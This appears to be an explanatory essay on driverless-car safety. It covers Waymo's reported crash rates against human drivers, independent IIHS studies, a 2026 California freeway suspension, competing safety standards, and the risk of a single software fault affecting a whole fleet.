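Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its own analysis of its crashes. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo reports the following rates:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
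| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

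The comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars with poor safety equipment. That is the right group for estimating how driverless cars change road safety overall, but a careful driver in a new car is safer than average. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars.

Independent researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers crashes up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars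 crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81% for injury crashes. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, and other companies don't publish theirs.

The results for single cities are less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for the districts where the cars drove most.

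Waymo's total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

By the break-even formula, these rates make it hard to justify paying someone to supervise every car on city streets. A safety driver paid $25 an hour in a car averaging 20 miles an hour costs $1.25 a mile. If the driver prevented half of all injury crashes, the average injury crash would have to cost about $3.7 million to justify that expense. Waymo's remote staff can help a car in an unusual situation, so its record doesn't show how the software would perform entirely alone.

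### The freeway suspension

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Similar incidents had led to a nationwide pause in May. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

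The 82% figure doesn't help much in judging the state's decision. Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. It also counts crashes, and Waymo says these incidents caused no crashes or injuries. A car that drives into a closed lane has made a serious error even if the lane is empty. A crash rate can be low because a system rarely errs or because its errors happened not to cause crashes, and near misses help show which.

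Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waiting for enough miles on each version would solve this problem but make it almost impossible to release improvements.

### How safe a driverless car should be

One possible standard requires a driverless car to be at least as safe as the average human driver. The argument for it is that any improvement saves lives. Suppose human drivers in some region would cause 100 deaths a year, and cars that are 20% safer could replace them now. If cars that are 90% safer will arrive in ten years either way, using the 20% safer cars until then would save 200 lives.

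But early use could also delay the better cars. RAND warned that a crash by an immature system could anger the public enough to stop the industry. In this example, a delay of just over two years would cancel the benefit. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from the company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

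Reimer prefers a stricter standard and thinks driverless cars need to be "magnitudes safer" than people for companies to expand. Many people seem to agree. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one. This is a larger gap than the Danish radiology staff wanted between AI and human readers. Waymo's reported injury crash rate is 5.6 times lower than the human rate, which meets the estimated standard for tolerance but not the 100-fold reduction. People may also act differently from how they answer questions about abstract risks, and Waymo already provides more than half a million rides a week.

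In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

A third standard, common in British safety law, requires a risk to be as low as is reasonably practicable. A company has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Under this standard, Waymo has to teach its cars to recognise closed lanes if it can do so at a reasonable cost, even if they already crash much less than human drivers. California's decision fits this standard, because the ban stays until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. But the standard is less useful for deciding when to start a service. A car could be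 as safe as its maker can reasonably make it and still be worse than a human driver, so it seems sensible to require the comparison with human drivers as well.

### When one fault affects a whole fleet

The break-even formula compares average losses, which can be a poor guide when thousands of cars run the same software. Suppose there are two fleets of 1,000 cars, and each crash kills one person. In the first fleet, each car has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of crashing each year. In the second, the only risk is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty update makes every car crash. Both fleets cause an average of one death a year.

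In the first fleet, the chance of ten or more deaths in a year is about one in nine million. If the risk rose sharply, the company would see deaths increase and could act. The second fleet has a 99% chance of going ten years without a death, but at some point 1,000 people would die at once. By the time anyone learned of the fault, it would be too late to prevent most of the harm.

If the probabilities are known, a regulator could reasonably treat 1,000 deaths as equally bad whether they happen together or apart, and spend the same amount to prevent either. But nobody can measure a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster from a few years of safe driving. If the true chance were one in 100, the second fleet would cause an average of ten deaths a year and still have a 90% chance of going a decade without a disaster.

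Using expected loss also assumes that later gains can make up for earlier losses, which isn't true when a loss ends the activity. A company with a 2% risk each year of an accident that would close it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, however profitable the risk is on average. Similarly, no number of cheap, successful rides makes up for a crash to the person it kills. There is more reason to wait for better evidence when the harm is permanent, but more people will die during the wait if human drivers are more dangerous than driverless cars.

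Companies can reduce the risk from a shared fault by releasing each update to a few cars first. Suppose a fault causes a crash every 100,000 miles and the fleet drives five million miles a week. Releasing the update to every car would cause about 50 crashes in the first week, while releasing it to 1% of them would cause about one crash every two weeks. Shared software also lets the company send the repair to every car. But a small trial won't reveal a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a citywide power cut that turns off all the traffic lights.

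The aviation rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is useful for such faults because it doesn't depend on estimating how likely they are. For driverless cars, it would require a way to stop each car safely without relying on the software that had failed.
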